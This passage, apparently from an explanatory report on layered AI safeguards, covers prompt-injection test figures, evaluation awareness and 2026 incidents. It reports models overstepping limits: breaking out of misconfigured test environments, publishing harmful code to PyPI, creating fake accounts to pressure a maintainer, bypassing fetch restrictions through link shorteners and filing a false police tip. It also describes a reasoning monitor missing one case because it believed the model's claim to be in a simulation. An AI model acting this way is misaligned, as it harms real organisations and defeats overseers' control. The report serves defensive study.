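| A user gets dangerous instructions | None | Refusal training and classifiers on the whole exchange | A new jailbreak |

The assistant also has no long-term memory. Ana has to approve a message only when the classifier finds personal data in it, so she sees few requests and has a specific reason to read each one carefully.

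This resembles the protection of a nuclear power station as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it. One system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects the plant if it begins to leave the safe range, and a simple, highly assured system shuts it down if it does leave. The limitation system is valuable because it makes expensive and disruptive emergency shutdowns less frequent, but nobody relies on it to guarantee safety. In the office, training and classifiers can similarly stop most attacks before the gate has to block them.

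The gate can also provide a very reliable alarm. Because the assistant never has a legitimate reason to email anyone except Maya, a request to email someone else means that an attacker has misled the model or that the model has made a mistake. Software can suspend the assistant after the first such request. Attackers could exploit this to interrupt its work, so the company needs someone who can quickly remove the offending message and restart the assistant. The resulting delay is usually acceptable for a summary.

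The design is still weak against attacks that plant a false figure in a summary. If ten messages a day contain such an attack, and training and the classifier together miss 0.25% of them, a false figure reaches Maya about once every 40 days. With the shared weaknesses in the earlier example, one reaches her about once every four days. If Maya makes large payments based on these summaries, neither rate is acceptable, and she should take the figures directly from the accounting system.

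### Whether extra layers make a system less safe

One objection to layering is that each added layer may itself fail. Knight and Leveson note that adding duplicate components can make a system less reliable overall. A classifier that reads all of Ana's mail is also another program that could leak it.

Layers can also interfere with one another. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power from two of its four engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. According to Littlewood and Rushby, two computers managed the fuel, and the system gave control to the one it rated healthier, but a fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.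 Investigators recommended that the separate device always be able to trigger the warning.

Adding filters also increases false alarms. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of honest messages, and either can block a message alone, together they may block nearly 2%. With 1,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks, there would be about 20 false alarms and ten real ones. A person who has to review them all will soon expect each alarm to be false.

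These are good reasons to keep the number of layers small and to design them together. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car with an automatic emergency brake. The main driving system has to account for what triggers the brake, or it will choose manoeuvres that are safe but cause a sudden stop. The car's safety layers also need to sense the road independently. If two of them rely on the same software to detect pedestrians, neither will react to a pedestrian the software misses. For the office assistant, this means the gate should read the recipient from the email itself instead of asking the model.

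False confidence comes mainly from multiplying failure rates without evidence that the safeguards fail independently. A company can test for independence by running the same attacks against each safeguard separately and counting how many get past both. If two safeguards each miss 5% of attacks, two or three attacks in 1,000 should get past both when the failures are independent, compared with about 26 when the safeguards have the weaknesses in the earlier example.

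Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical software requires. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that there is no feasible way to validate this assumption, but they think engineers can gain modest confidence in independence and can detect signs that it is absent.

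A company should therefore use the miss rate measured for the whole combination, and remove any layer that neither noticeably lowers that rate nor provides another benefit, such as recovery. The objection is strongest against a stack of similar classifiers and much weaker against a small gate with a narrow purpose, because such a gate adds little code and keeps working when the more complicated safeguards fail.

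## Testing the whole system and responding when a restriction fails

A company that measures how often attacks get past all its safeguards together can still misjudge the risk if its testers used the wrong attacks. Published security figures have the same weakness. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains. Anyone judging a security claim needs four details about the test behind it:

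- who the attacker was, and whether the attacker knew the defence
- how many attempts the attacker had
- which harm the testers counted
- which safeguards were on

Suppose a supplier says its office assistant resisted 98% of attacks. The testers may have sent each planted email only once and counted an attack as successful only if a message reached an outside address. If so, the result doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the email after each failure, or an attack that gets a false progress figure to the manager. If the testers also left on a gate that the buyer must switch off to answer clients, the result doesn't apply to the buyer even for leaks.

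### Why fixed sets of attacks mislead

Testers often use a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. A developer can adjust the defence until it blocks all of them, but may learn little about how it would handle a new attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attackers beat most of twelve published defences over 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero.

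Fixed sets of attacks are still useful for checking that an update has not made a system worse, because they take few resources to run and testers can repeat them exactly. But the success rate in any test is only a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve.

An adaptive tester facing a deterministic safeguard looks for a second route to the mail server, a wrong label, or an approved domain that has expired, because new wording alone cannot get past the safeguard. Testers should therefore receive the system's full list of tools, permissions and exceptions. An attacker might need weeks to work these out, but if the company withholds them from its testers, the test mainly measures how well the company keeps them secret.

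### Prompt-injection figures from 2026

Anthropic publishes attack success rates in its system cards, the long technical reports that accompany its models. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) a figure for Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder those for Claude Opus 5:

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding | 200 | 0% |
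| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Fable 5 (June) | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 (July) | Web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

In tests, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its screen, attackers who had enough attempts succeeded most of the time. A buyer who saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk in an office.

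They also show why testers have to measure repeated attempts directly. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would reach 79% after eight attempts, but this attacker needed about 200. The attack must have succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed almost every time in others, so extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would have overstated the danger in this case.

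The meaning of Fable 5's 0.41% figure depends on what it counts. If it is the share of single attempts that succeed, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts at one scenario has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, an attacker who makes 200 attempts almost always fails. An assessor should find out which rate it is before relying on it.

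Resistance to prompt injection has clearly improved. In the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. But 129 browser scenarios without a successful attack are too few to support The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will meet, the 3/p rule would only show that the true success rate is below about 2.3%.

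Anthropic has also tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. It reports results for the model alone and for the model with its safeguards, so a buyer can see how much protection would remain if the safeguards failed. An attacker who invents a new technique could do better than the one in the test.

### Models that recognise a test

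A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six handled these situations worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong.

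The tests overstated the risk for those models, but they could understate it for another model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, so readers can't correct for it.

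Engineers can avoid this problem when testing an email gate by having a simple program, instead of the model, make the forbidden requests.

### Anthropic's tests that reached the internet

Several incidents in 2026 tested restrictions in practice. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation (Fortune, 2026). A week later, on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations.

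In an assessment published in September, Anthropic described its three incidents and a fourth. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional exercise. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is standard in such evaluations, the models also ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released models.

In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, a public site that supplies most of the packages Python programmers install. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that the model did not reach these systems or know of them. They fetched the package during their normal work. A designer who had listed only the systems the agent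 could contact would have missed these 15.

The network block was missing, and little else limited the harm. The models stayed within their assigned exercise and did not hide what they did. One stopped attacking after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued.

Detection was slow. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed the activity, according to Fortune. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access. The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

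Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That seems right, and it is good evidence for restricting authority. The failed isolation also means nobody had checked the restriction well enough. Before each run, a program inside the environment could try to reach an outside address, and the run would start only if the attempt failed.

Newer training made the models safer, but not reliably safe. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

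Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably, and Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three. But new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation and the monitor relied on those statements. A monitor that relies on the model's own account can repeat the model's mistakes, so at least one monitor should check only the model's actions.

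Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the live classifier, which looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. METR, which doubted the strength of Anthropic's monitoring in its October review, agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

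The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. It left internet access on deliberately and ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes these findings.

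Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The network restriction that should have blocked the attack was missing, and the maintainer's care stopped it instead. AISI detected the breaches on 28 July, less than four weeks after the July test began. It has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts and is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to future tests.

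Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but AISI says that the conditions do not reflect how customers use Mythos 5, so this is not an estimate for any product. However, iTnews notes that Mythos 5, which only invited organisations can use, ships without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. An invited organisation that gives it open internet access would come closer to AISI's conditions than most customers do.

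AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The written warning therefore could not replace a network control.

### Working around a restriction

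In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data protected by an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

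In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. The restrictions left another route open. For example, if a fetching tool checks only the address the model supplies, a short link can hide the real destination. The tool has to check every address in the chain of redirects, including the last.

Anthropic calls the impact minimal. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

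Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should prevent similar incidents there, whatever the models try to do. It also stops the company from seeing in these tests how a model behaves on live websites. Testers could use stored copies of websites, much as Lockdown Mode uses cached pages, but a stored copy cannot respond to everything an agent does.

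### Entry through third-party software

Researchers at Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, ran AI agents against Anthropic under its bug-bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. Within 12 hours they got into the company's internal systems, not its models, through third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's, says that they reached meeting notes, salary details and internal messages.

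According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days attacking the company's own software, but the restrictions on that software held. The outside tools, however, had enough authority inside the company to provide another way in. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post, called this a common and difficult problem but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

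Separation between systems limited the harm. The researchers saw some customers' contact and account details but did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

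The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the programme's rules, while Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible. Each has a commercial interest in its version. They agree on the route, which is the most useful part for anyone securing a similar company.

### Signs that a restriction is failing

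A restriction can weaken for months before anyone gets past it. Four signs are fairly easy to measure.

The first is a growing list of exceptions. Each approved domain or extra recipient may be reasonable, but a list that only gets longer probably contains exceptions that nobody needs. Every exception should have an owner and an expiry date, so that it ends unless someone renews it. This rule would have made Salesforce's expired domain easier to catch.

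Unused permissions are another sign. If an agent has not used a tool for three months, removing its access will probably disrupt little, whereas an attacker could use that access at any time. Similarly, a third-party sales tool that a company tried once and forgot may still have access to the company's customer records.

People may also be approving requests without reading them. If they approve nearly every request within a second or two, that suggests they are, though the requests could also be harmless and simple. A better test is to insert an occasional fake request that a careful reviewer would refuse, with software that blocks it even if the reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, a count of approvals alone would not have revealed that most people accepted the dangerous command.

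Finally, blocked actions may pile up with nobody reviewing them. An agent may try another route after one fails, as Claude did with its October workarounds, so a blocked request can be the only warning before a successful one. The list of blocked actions may also be empty because the gate is disconnected. Engineers can check for this by occasionally making a forbidden request themselves.

### After a failure

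Once a company has stopped an agent and revoked its credentials, it has to find out whether similar incidents happened earlier. IANS Research's *Anthropic's AI Models Hacked Three Organizations During Testing* (2026) recommends keeping tamper-resistant logs that let investigators reconstruct an agent's actions months later, and searching back to the first use of the affected models. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days could not find out in August what an agent did in January.

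IANS Research also advises companies to deal with exposed services, weak identity controls and insecure software suppliers before buying AI-specific defences, because agents mainly speed up attacks on existing weaknesses. The Cathedral incident fits that advice well. After repairing the fault, engineers should add the failed route to their fixed set of tests, then have someone try to get around the repair.

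### Questions for an assessor

- Which harms does the security claim cover, and which attackers?
- How many attempts did the testers allow, and could they change the attack after each failure?
- Will every safeguard that was on during the test also be on in use?
- Which restrictions does ordinary code enforce, and when did someone last try to break each one?
- What could the agent affect indirectly, through third-party software or public repositories?
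- Who reviews blocked actions, and how soon?
- When did the company last remove a permission or an exception?
- How far back can investigators reconstruct what the agent did?
- Who can stop the agent outside office hours, and how long did it take in the last drill?
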